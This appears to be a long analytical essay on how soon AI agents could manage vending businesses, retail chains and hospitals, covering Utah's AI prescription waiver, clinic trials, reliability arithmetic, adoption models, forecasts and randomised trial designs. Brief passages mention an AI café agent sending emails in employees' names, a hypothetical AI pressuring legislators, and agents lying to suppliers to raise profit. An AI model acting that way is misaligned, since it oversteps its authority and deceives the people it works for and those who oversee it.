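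The state's best reply is that ordinary renewals are often careless too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But the office conceded in its memo that a pharmacist talks to the customer, and that full records matter most for patients with long-term illness. It still chose not to require access to those records, partly because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline both why they did so.

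Delay can also harm patients. The office cites an estimate linking failure to take prescribed medicines to 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. If that share also applies to deaths, it would amount to 37,500 a year. But some of those patients cannot afford the drug, and faster renewals would not help them. In its status update, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

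A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) objected that Doctronic's AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A patient could report a reading from a home monitor, but the AI could not verify it.

### Examining the patient

Forward, an American chain of clinics, tried to automate the examination. In November 2023 it launched CarePods, unstaffed booths for places such as shopping centres and gyms, which patients could use for $99 a month. Patients followed instructions on a screen, scanned their bodies and used a device to take their own blood. Doctors working elsewhere wrote any prescriptions. Forward closed a year later, after opening only a handful of booths.

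Business Insider reported that blood draws in the CarePods often failed and that people got stuck inside the booths during testing. A failed draw ended the visit because there was no nurse in the booth to try the other arm, as there would be in a clinic. Physical examination was the main technical limit, and the company ran out of time to overcome it. Regulators did not close the CarePods.

A clinic in Al-Ahsa, in eastern Saudi Arabia, avoided this problem by having human staff on site. The Chinese company Synyi AI opened it in April 2025 with a local hospital group, Almoosa Health. Patients describe their symptoms to an AI on a tablet, and human assistants help take heart tracings and X-rays. The AI then proposes a treatment plan, which a doctor reviews and signs without necessarily seeing the patient.

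Synyi's system initially covered about 30 respiratory illnesses. Synyi told Bloomberg that the system's error rate in earlier tests was below 0.3 per cent, but this is the company's own figure, and it means little unless we know what counted as an error. A doctor's signature was required because the system did not have permission to work without one; Synyi was running the clinic as a trial to collect evidence for the Saudi authorities. The short list of illnesses suggests that the system's abilities were limited too.

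The Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health left every decision to its clinicians and gave some of them an AI tool for advice. The tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked the notes they typed during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a possible serious mistake. Penda and OpenAI compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total at 15 clinics in Nairobi, and had independent doctors rate a sample of more than 5,000.

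Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that, by the raters' standards, about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. Even with the tool, more than a quarter of visits had a wrong or incomplete diagnosis.

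The study found no clear difference in how many patients later felt better, and Penda planned a further trial with the health organisation PATH to measure patients' outcomes. The clinicians remained in charge, so permission was not an obstacle. The limit was the combined ability of clinician and software. The tool had only the information that the clinician had noticed and typed. At first clinicians often ignored its red warnings, and errors fell only after Penda coached them. The results are good evidence for AI as a second opinion, but they don't show how the same model would do alone.

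### How permission arrives in steps

Utah waived the rules to let AI do one narrow medical task, so it never had to decide whether AI may practise medicine. It had doctors check everything and planned to reduce the checks as evidence came in. Each step is easier to accept than the whole change at once, and the state can cancel the agreement at any time.

| Step | What happened in Utah | Time taken |
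|---|---|---|
| A body that can grant waivers | The AI office opened in July 2024, according to Government Technology | – |
| A waiver for a narrow task | The state and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025 | 15 months after the office opened |
| Full review before each renewal | The service went live in January 2026 | Still under way after seven months |
| Full review afterwards, then sampling | Planned for after the first 250 patients | Neither had begun after seven months |
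| Wider scope | The state approved a trial of first-time acne prescriptions in October 2026 | Nine months after Doctronic's launch |

Utah widened the scope of its trials before any published sign that Doctronic's checks had been relaxed. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla Health's acne service, which costs from $4.99 a month and has its own three stages of review. *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) notes that doctors must still review every case. Utah approved two other trials at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans. All three could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

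Full review, in which a doctor checks every renewal, is the step most likely to drag on. The AI saves little medical labour during this step, so the company has a strong reason to move to the next one. The state has less reason to hurry. Its office wrote that it would like to see less overcaution in the long term, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen". The original agreement allowed one extension of up to a year. The state has presumably granted it, since the trial was still running in December, more than 13 months after the signing.

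Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an approved system without the same scrutiny. Utah may respond with a law, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft of 24 November 2026. The draft would allow AI to act before a clinician's review only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. No agreement could waive malpractice liability, and patients could sue whoever controls such a system as they would a health care provider.

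The draft also defines "meaningful review" as a clinician looking at each patient's result before it takes effect, with the power to reject it. Checking a sample would not count, and neither would review by someone with too many cases or too little time. This definition would deal with much of the rubber-stamping problem if the state can enforce it.

Another part of the draft may work against this, because it would presume that a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation acted properly unless the error was reasonably detectable. Disagreeing with the AI is riskier. In an experiment with 652 adults, 56 per cent sided against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, but 73 per cent did so when an AI had flagged the bleed. Doctors who are unsure therefore have a legal reason to agree with the software.

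A state waiver also does not exempt a company from federal law. Some legal scholars argue that software that prescribes is a medical device and needs federal scrutiny. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but a later administration could take a different view. Other states would also have to approve such systems themselves. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, while Texas and Wyoming have waiver programmes similar to Utah's. In December 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions, according to Landi's *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (2026). If its members adopt the recommendations, the next state may take longer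 than Utah's 15 months to grant a first waiver.

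## Why the sectors differ: regulation, physical work and ability

Lichtenberg put the gaps between Petersson's three estimates down to regulatory complexity and physical unpredictability, "not intelligence". Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. AI can already make the management decisions in vending, large retail and health care, or soon will be able to.
2. The sectors differ in how much the law reserves for people and in how unpredictable their physical work is.
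3. Those differences account for the gaps between zero, two and five years.

The explanation accounts fairly well for the gap between large retail and hospitals, but poorly for the gap between vending and large retail, because the law lets an AI make nearly all the decisions in both of those sectors and the AI agents themselves have caused most of the problems so far.

### The cases side by side

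| Business | Rules that need a person | Physical unpredictability | Cost of an error | Demands at once | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office fridge | Almost none | Low | Usually a few dollars | Few, but sometimes dozens of messages | Loss-making discounts, belief in forged documents, lost orders |
| Twenty simulated machines (AutoVend) | None | Very low | Usually tens of yuan | 20 sites | Wasted visits, repeated orders, empty machines |
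| San Francisco shop | A legal employer | Moderate | From a candle to somebody's job | A few staff, suppliers and customers | Forgotten policy, lost rota, overstocking, failed payments |
| Stockholm café | BankID signatures, a licensee for alcohol | Moderate, since food spoils | From a missing sandwich to food poisoning | Much as in the shop | Unusable ingredients, missed bread deadlines, emails in employees' names |
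| Large retail chain | Pharmacists, licence holders, directors, two officers who certify the accounts | Moderate in each shop, but there are thousands of shops | From a tin of soup to a law broken across a state | Perhaps a million decisions a day | No AI has run one. In a simulated supermarket, agents chose poor suppliers and neglected most products |
| Hospital | A chief executive, and a registered nurse for staffing | High | Up to a patient's death | Hundreds of patients on dozens of wards | No AI has run one. In Medicare's pilot in Texas, physicians reversed most of the initial refusals |

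Nearly everything in the table gets harder from the fridge to the hospital. A hospital has more rules than a fridge, but its errors are also more serious and more people want something at the same moment. Three estimates cannot show which cause matters, because almost any one cause would put the sectors in the same order. The failures are better evidence because they show what stopped an agent from doing well, but for chains and hospitals they come only from simulations and narrower tools.

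### Is AI able enough?

Ability is among the causes, because AutoVend involves no permits or breakages and four of its five models still earned less than a set of formulas. In one Kimi K3 run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items and drew up 49 restocking instructions for seven sites. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse held too little of the particular products requested. The agent then ended the day and waited for a delivery. GPT-6.1 Sol earned more than the formulas but was worse at deciding which products each site should get. Its allocation scored 7 per cent below the best rearrangement of the same goods, compared with 2.6 per cent for the formulas.

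Most of the known failures at Andon Market, such as Luna forgetting the attendance policy, also came from the agent or its software, not from permits or accidents.

A defender of Lichtenberg's sentence could answer that these are failures of reliability, not intelligence. Luna did judge the late employee's case sensibly once somebody gave it the facts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will transform the economy over decades. They call a "capability-reliability gap" a major barrier to useful agents. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they have since co-written a paper on measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Two agents can both be right 99 times in 100, yet one makes scattered mistakes in small orders, which an owner could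 tolerate, while the other pays every forged invoice.

The sentence may be true if "intelligence" means cleverness at a single problem. But a manager must also be reliable, and an unreliable agent cannot manage as well as a person.

Demonstrations often leave it unclear how reliable the agents were. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system, and that the final run had needed no human guidance or corrections. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that Google had not clearly said whether anyone restarted agents by hand, approved steps or fixed anything. Andon Labs' accounts are also unclear about reliability, because they do not say how many times people intervened.

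Petersson's figures suggest that he thinks AI will need time before it can manage a large chain. His date for Walmart is two years away, at about the time he expects AI to become smarter than humans. That delay would be hard to explain if today's models could already do the job.

Results in simulated vending have improved quickly, so the claim that AI will soon be capable enough is easier to defend. But an agent's average performance can improve while its worst cases stay bad. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on this with three forecasters who expect much faster progress. All five thought AI might still be unfit for "high-assurance settings" in 2029, and said they would not be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight. The three forecasters have since moved their predicted dates considerably earlier,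 so they may no longer agree.

### One decision in a thousand

How reliable an agent has to be depends on how many decisions it makes. If it makes *n* decisions a day and each has a probability *p* of needing a person to rescue it, the expected number of rescues a day is *n* × *p*. At a rate of one rescue in every 1,000 decisions, that is *n*/1,000 rescues a day.

If an AI agent needs rescuing once in every 1,000 decisions, one that makes 20 decisions a day for a vending fridge needs a rescue every 50 days, while one that makes a million a day for a retail chain needs 1,000 rescues a day. To need rescuing as rarely as the fridge's agent, the chain's agent would have to go wrong only once in 50 million decisions. The same model could therefore be good enough for vending and far from good enough for Walmart, even if both businesses had the same rules and no physical surprises.

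A retail chain can have staff correct more of an AI's mistakes than the operator of a vending fridge can, however. If each correction took 15 minutes, 1,000 would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts, which is very few for a company of Walmart's size. Finding the 1,000 bad decisions among a million is the expensive part. If people had to spend five minutes checking each decision, which might be long enough to notice that a supplier is unsuitable, the chain would need more than 10,000 of them and would have recreated a good part of its management.

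The average also doesn't show when the errors happen. Human managers in different shops mostly make different mistakes on different days, but copies of one agent share the same weaknesses, so a misread rule or a faulty update can affect every shop at once. A chain that made no bad decisions for 99 days and 100,000 on the hundredth would have the same average of 1,000 a day, but its staff could not deal with them all in time.

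In a hospital, the severity of each error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 management decisions a day, gets one in every 1,000 wrong, and seriously harms a patient in one of every 100 of those cases. It would seriously harm about 18 patients a year. The fridge's agent, with the same error rate, would make about seven mistakes a year, most of them costing a few dollars.

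The one advantage of scale is faster learning. Engineers at a chain would have 1,000 failures a day to study and could fix the common ones quickly, whereas an owner with one fridge would see seven a year. Hospitals would have fewer failures to learn from than chains, and could not let the agent fail more often just to collect data.

The number of simultaneous demands overwhelmed Fortune's agent, which is a separate problem from the daily total. Lichtenberg says Andon Labs' businesses use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. More sub-agents could answer more requests at once, but the lead agent would still have to detect when two of them promise the same stock to different customers.

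### What physical work and regulation explain

An AI manager can hire people for the physical work, as Luna did. Petersson joked to Fortune that "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning no interface through which software can control one, but a barista can operate it. Retail chains and hospitals already employ the people they need. The need for physical labour therefore does little to explain why health care should take five years longer than vending.

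Information about current conditions is harder to buy. A stock sensor makes a fridge easy to monitor, but conditions on a hospital ward can change within the hour, and the nurses who know about them are busy. Exceptions, such as a delivery driver at a locked door or a patient who keeps climbing out of bed, are also harder to handle because the AI agent needs to understand the place as well as the rules.

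Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each one. This would be easier in a chain, because an agent could reuse most of what it learned in one Walmart in the next, while independent hospitals differ in their layouts, staff and habits. The difficulty of sensing physical surroundings and handling exceptions is therefore a plausible reason for health care to come last. It is a weaker reason to put Walmart two years after vending, because planning a chain's restocking and logistics is probably no more unpredictable for an agent than running a café.

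Regulation makes very little difference between vending and retail, because the law requires only a few people at a retail chain, and they could keep their jobs while an AI made most of the other decisions.

Regulation is one difference between retail and hospitals. Medicare's rules require a registered nurse to decide how many nurses each area of a hospital needs, but no law requires a named professional to decide how many tills a supermarket opens. The rules also vary widely between kinds of health care business, and governments can act quickly on narrow tasks, as Utah did with prescription renewals.

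Many of these rules exist because nobody can be sure in advance that software will work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. A regulator who insists on a human decision after a failure like this does so because they doubt the software's ability. Some of the delay that Lichtenberg attributes to regulation is therefore the time it takes to prove that the AI is good enough.

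### Causes the explanation leaves out

Liability can deter an owner from letting AI run a business even where no rule forbids it. Insurers prefer to have years of claims data before they set a price, and no AI-run chain or hospital has produced any. A bad sandwich might cost a few thousand dollars in damages and an understaffed ward millions, so the sectors would rank in the same order by liability as by regulation.

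The cost of fitting AI into a business suggests a different order. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. They spend about 6 per cent of their time checking food quality by eye, so a camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. An industrial bakery could spread the cost over many more workers. By this reasoning, of the American work that computer vision could affect, only 23 per cent, measured by pay, made economic sense to automate. The figure rises to as much as 88 per cent if suppliers sell one system to a whole industry.

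Those estimates predate today's language models, which need far less customisation, so the percentages are out of date, but the point about scale still holds. Walmart could spread the cost of a good AI manager over thousands of shops, while a vending operator with ten old machines would have to buy new equipment before an agent could track their stock. On cost alone, Walmart might well adopt AI management before most vending companies do. Small operators could catch up if a platform such as Andon Labs' Pion spread the cost among them.

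Ability also limits AI managers because they need judgement to resist people who try to cheat them, as the Wall Street Journal's reporters did. An error rate measured with honest customers is little use for predicting these losses, because a dishonest customer will look for the one request in a thousand that works and then repeat it. At an office fridge, the loss might be a PlayStation, but in a chain the same trick might work in every shop until somebody noticed. A hospital deals with suppliers, insurers and drug seekers, who often have more to gain than the reporters did.

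Owners have mixed incentives to use AI as a manager. The owner of a small vending company is often also its manager, and would save time but no salary. Walmart's executives could save a great deal by replacing managers, but would need them to teach the AI how the shops work. In a hospital, one serious error can cost more than a manager earns in a decade, so cheaper management is a poor reason to take the risk. A start-up with no managers has the strongest incentive, which makes Petersson's warning about AI-first rivals more plausible in vending and online retail than in hospitals.

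### When more intelligence stops helping

A simple model shows how these causes combine:

D = max(A, P, W) + L

D is the date when a business adopts AI to run it. A is the date when AI is able to run the business, and P is the date when it is permitted to. W is the date when physical operation becomes workable, meaning that staff, sensors and equipment can reliably give the AI current information and carry out its decisions. The business has to wait for the latest of A, P and W. L is the further delay while companies end contracts, connect their systems and learn to trust the AI.

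The numbers below are illustrations, in years from December 2026:

| Business | A | P | W | L | Adoption (D) | Adoption if AI were able today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Large retail chain | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Hospital | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

Better AI brings adoption forward for the vending company until the AI is able to run the business, and after that only the delay remains. It also helps the chain, but having capable AI in less than a year would not speed adoption further, because fixing the cameras and stock records takes a year. It does not help the hospital, which would wait nine years for permission even if the AI were ready now.

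Lichtenberg's explanation fits this hospital, where AI has the ability to run the business before it has permission or a workable way to do the physical work. But it doesn't hold for every sector. For the chain, ability comes last, so intelligence matters most.

The model treats the dates as independent, but they may not be. Suppose regulators will allow an AI to run a hospital after a four-year trial, which can begin only when the AI is good enough. If ability takes five years, permission still comes in nine. But if ability took two years, permission would come in six and adoption in 12. Better AI would save three years, and physical operation would limit any further saving. If legislators instead want a human to be accountable, regardless of what the trial shows, permission stays at nine years and better AI saves no time.

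Owners may also adopt AI before it manages a business as well as a person does, if they would accept a slightly worse manager at a tenth of the price. The model's dates would then be too late for cheap, low-risk businesses.

### Would more capable AI shorten the delays?

Companies' use of AI so far suggests that the delay is considerable. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, compared with more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, and that share was flat. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global sees no payoff outside the technology sector, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*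 (2026).

A firm can count as using AI if its staff draft emails with a chatbot, so the share that has handed its management to AI must be far smaller than a quarter. Computing and publishing firms lead in AI use, but this could be because they have little physical work, few licences or staff who understand the technology, so their lead does not settle why sectors differ.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect such delays to last. They argue that AI progress has four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of new methods, the building of products, the first use of those products and their spread through the economy. In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan lists reliability, safety, learning curves, organisational change, and laws and norms among these limits.

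Their main historical example is electricity. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how people worked. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. O'Reilly quotes a more recent example from Narayanan. About a year after OpenAI began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of paying users used them on a given day. That delay was unusually easy to remove, though, because OpenAI could make a reasoning model the default.

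The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study that found 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool. In the group's view, general AI spreads easily because people can work with it much as they would with a colleague. The group also doubts that learning must take decades, since teenagers learn to drive in months, and it expects superintelligent AI to help cut red tape.

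Which side is right may depend on the sector. In vending and retail, the argument about aggressive users is strong, because a start-up can open a shop without a special licence and undercut its rivals. More capable agents could also shorten much of the delay by connecting a company's old software and writing down what its staff know. Factory owners in the 1890s had to redesign their factories without any such help from electricity.

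The argument for slow change is stronger in hospitals. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can ignore the answer, so widespread use of this kind is weak evidence of when hospitals will hand over their management. Better AI could design a trial and do its paperwork in days, but counting deaths within 30 days of admission still takes 30 days, and a large trial needs many thousands of patients. Persuading legislators to accept the result would take longer still, and if an AI sped this up by pressuring them, there would be good reason to keep it out of hospitals.

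Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat these obstacles as permanent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but want to reform the institutions that cause delays. They ask, for example, whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing. A similar reform in health care management might let hospitals hand purchasing over to AI first and staffing much later, with separate evidence for each.

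The two camps also disagree less about the next few years than the titles of their work suggest. In their joint article for Asterisk, they agreed that AI will spread gradually until it can do virtually everything top human professionals can do, and that if such AI arrived within a decade, the world would no longer be normal. Petersson's estimates therefore depend heavily on whether such AI arrives before 2031.

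Even on the slower path, AI could effectively run businesses that are nominally headed by humans. According to a forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan described in an interview a future where human chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. A hospital with such a chief executive could still meet Medicare's requirement for a person in charge.

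## Other forecasts, and how to test these estimates

Forecasters who publish their methods disagree widely about when AI will be able to do all office work. One group thinks it could happen before 2028, while a panel of experts puts a similar milestone at around 2050. Neither asked when AI could run a vending company, a retail chain or a hospital. Their forecasts therefore can't confirm or refute Petersson's estimates, but trials in real businesses could.

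### A panel that expects a long wait

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The survey described an AI system on general sale that costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.

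The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

The 2050 date excludes the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50 per cent only when the probability conditional on it happening this century reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts put that conditional probability at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so a straight line between the two dates gives roughly 2057.

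An AI could run a supermarket as well as an average manager without meeting this standard, because it could still be worse than the best lawyers and architects. A date of 2050 for the panel's milestone is therefore compatible with Petersson's estimate of 2028 for large retail.

The panel may also be too cautious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how many hours the task would take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so more than four fifths of the rise the median expert predicted had already happened.

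### A group that expects 2027

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, AI will be able to make Walmart's management decisions before Petersson's date, and do a hospital's office work more than three years before his date for health care.

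Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. They then extrapolate several trends, including AI's judgement about which research to pursue and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. In most of these simple projections, an AI better than the best human researchers arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A fuller model, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development, gives an earlier date.

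The evidence is thin for such a specific forecast. It depends heavily on one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching the 1.7 figure by November. That is a good reason to expect faster progress, but also to distrust the model. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although the group wants companies to slow it.

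The group has checked its earlier predictions, which few forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Their forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that other people's have too. Only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

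### Older questions about shops and surgeons

An older survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), did ask about particular occupations. The machine learning researchers surveyed expected AI to outperform people at working in retail by 2031 and at surgery by 2053. Petersson also puts retail before health care, but three years apart rather than 22. The survey asked about selling goods and operating on patients, whereas Petersson was probably talking about management. Software could be drawing up surgeons' schedules decades before a robot can perform their operations.

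The same researchers expected AI to be able to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. They also gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years, and the same chance of automating all human jobs within 120 years. An AI that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 75-year gap must come from how the questions were worded. Petersson's remarks had no agreed wording, and the gaps between his dates are only two and three years.

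A newer study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), tests AI on tasks closer to everyday office work. Experienced workers judged its performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70 per cent by autumn 2025. If the trend continues, they will complete most text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" quality 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

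An AI manager with those success rates would still fail at some task in many weeks. If a week's work contains 20 such tasks and failures are independent, an AI that succeeds at 97 per cent of tasks would get through 54 per cent of weeks without a failure, and one that succeeds at 88 per cent would get through only 8 per cent. Somebody would have to find and fix the failures, so the study supports an early date for AI doing most of a manager's tasks and a later one for AI replacing the manager.

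### Shadow operation

Petersson suggests measuring how far AI is from running a business through shadow operation, in which the AI makes decisions but nobody carries them out. This is cheap and puts no customer at risk, but the results of the AI's decisions can't be observed.

For some decisions, a company can work out what would have happened if it had followed the agent instead of the manager. Suppose a shop manager orders 100 sandwiches and sells 80. If the agent would have ordered 90, the shop would have thrown away ten instead of 20, so the agent's order was better. But if the manager orders 80 and sells out, nobody can tell whether the agent's order of 100 would have sold. Prices are even harder to compare, because if the manager charges $2.00 for a drink and the agent would have charged $2.20, the company knows only how many it sold at $2.00.

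The agent also never faces the consequences of its mistakes. If it orders too much on Monday, the stockroom on Tuesday still holds only what the human manager bought, so unsold stock from the agent's bad orders can't build up over the month. And because the agent can't spend money, nobody tries to cheat it with forged documents like the ones that fooled Claudius.

Shadow operation is still useful as a first test. A company can score the agent's sales forecasts against real sales, and a lawyer can spot an illegal contract before anyone signs it. Cases where the agent and a store manager disagree are also worth studying, though the disagreement alone doesn't show who was right. If they agree on 98 per cent of orders, the other 2 per cent might contain the agent's best ideas or its most expensive errors.

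When the agent and the manager disagree about a small decision, a company could sometimes toss a coin to choose between them. If they propose different quantities of soup, the company could send the supplier the order chosen by the toss, then compare the results after a few thousand orders. This does not work for decisions that affect one another, because combining half of one staff rota with half of another, for example, may leave the shop with nobody working on Saturday.

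### A randomised trial across shops

To test whether AI can do a manager's whole job, a chain would have to randomly assign entire shops to an AI or a human manager for at least a year. Without random assignment, the company would be tempted to give the AI its easiest shops.

The number of shops needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results, which measures how much they vary from shop to shop, and δ is the smallest difference the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as δ.

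Suppose the chain measures each shop's annual profit as a percentage of its budget. If shops typically vary by 8 points and a difference of 2 points would matter to the owners, the calculation is:

n = 2 × 2.8² × 8² / 2² = 2 × 7.84 × 16 ≈ 251

The chain would need 251 shops in each group. With 50 per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more. To detect a difference of 1 point, it would need more than 1,000 per group. Good records would reduce the requirement from 251 shops per group to 126 if last year's results and a shop's location explain half of the variation.

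A third group should use conventional software that follows fixed formulas, with as little human discretion as possible. Otherwise a chain might credit the language model with gains that cheaper software could have produced. Three groups of 251 shops would total 753, about 16 per cent of Walmart's American shops.

The trial should test whether the AI manages at least as well as people, and finding no difference in a small trial isn't enough to show that. The chain should decide in advance how large a shortfall from the AI it would accept, say 2 points, and require the results to rule out a larger one. If the AI and the human managers are equally good, a trial with 251 shops per group has an 80 per cent chance of meeting that requirement.

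The formula assumes that shops' results are independent. But copies of one agent can all fail in the same week, and adding shops would not average out the resulting error. Nearby shops also compete for customers. If an AI-managed shop cuts its prices and takes trade from a human-managed one, both the gain and the loss will make the AI look better, although the chain has earned nothing extra. Assigning whole towns instead of single shops would reduce this problem but would require more shops.

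The chain also has to decide whether to upgrade the model during the year. If it keeps the same model throughout, the result will be easy to interpret but out of date when published. If it allows upgrades and records each change, it will test what an owner actually buys, which is a service that changes every few months.

### What to measure

Profit alone would be a poor test, because an agent can raise it for a while by lying to suppliers or wearing out the staff. Five measures would cover most of what matters:

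| Measure | How to count it | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after model costs | Subtract the cost of computing and of every hour people spend helping the agent | Running down stock or skipping repairs raises profit for a few months |
| Interventions per week | Record approvals, corrections and replaced decisions separately, with the time each took | Staff may ignore bad instructions without telling anyone, and approvers may stop reading |
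| Legal breaches | Have outsiders check a random sample of rotas, prices, contracts and messages, including for lies | Closer checks find more breaches, so every group needs the same checks |
| Staff turnover | Count resignations and dismissals separately | A lenient agent may keep people who ought to leave |
| Patient harm | Count deaths, falls, infections and medication errors, allowing for how ill the patients were | A hospital that admits healthier patients looks safer |

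Computing costs can determine whether a small business makes a profit. In September, Andon Market's revenue was far below the cost of running its AI model, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes.

Estimating the rate of rare events takes more data than estimating profit. If 251 AI-managed shops went a year without a serious legal breach, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 breaches per 100 shops a year, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, Walmart's American shops would have about 55 serious breaches a year.

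### Pion as a source of trials

Few chains are likely to volunteer 753 shops, but thousands of small businesses could produce useful evidence sooner. Much of that evidence could come from Pion, the platform that Andon Labs opened to outsiders as a research preview in September 2026. Pion gives an agent email, a phone line, banking, a web browser and a secure computer. Andon Labs calls it "an agent designed to run any company fully autonomously" and wants it to produce many more experiments, in more kinds of business, than Andon Labs could run itself.

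Success stories from Pion would be weak evidence. If 1,000 owners try it and 50 make a profit, Andon Labs could publicize those 50 and leave out the 950 that closed. To fix this, it would need to list every business when it opens and later publish what happened to each one. For each business, it should report the model used, the profit after model costs, the number of interventions and any legal breaches. It could remove the owners' names, which aren't needed to judge the AI.

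Pion's waiting list would also make a randomised trial easy to run. Andon Labs could take established businesses that have applied, admit a random half now and the rest six months later, and compare the two halves just before the second half joins. Profits vary much more among small businesses than among the shops of one chain, but the required sample size depends only on the ratio of σ to δ. If σ is 40 points and the trial needs to detect a difference of 10 points, the ratio is four, as in the retail example, and each half again needs 251 businesses.

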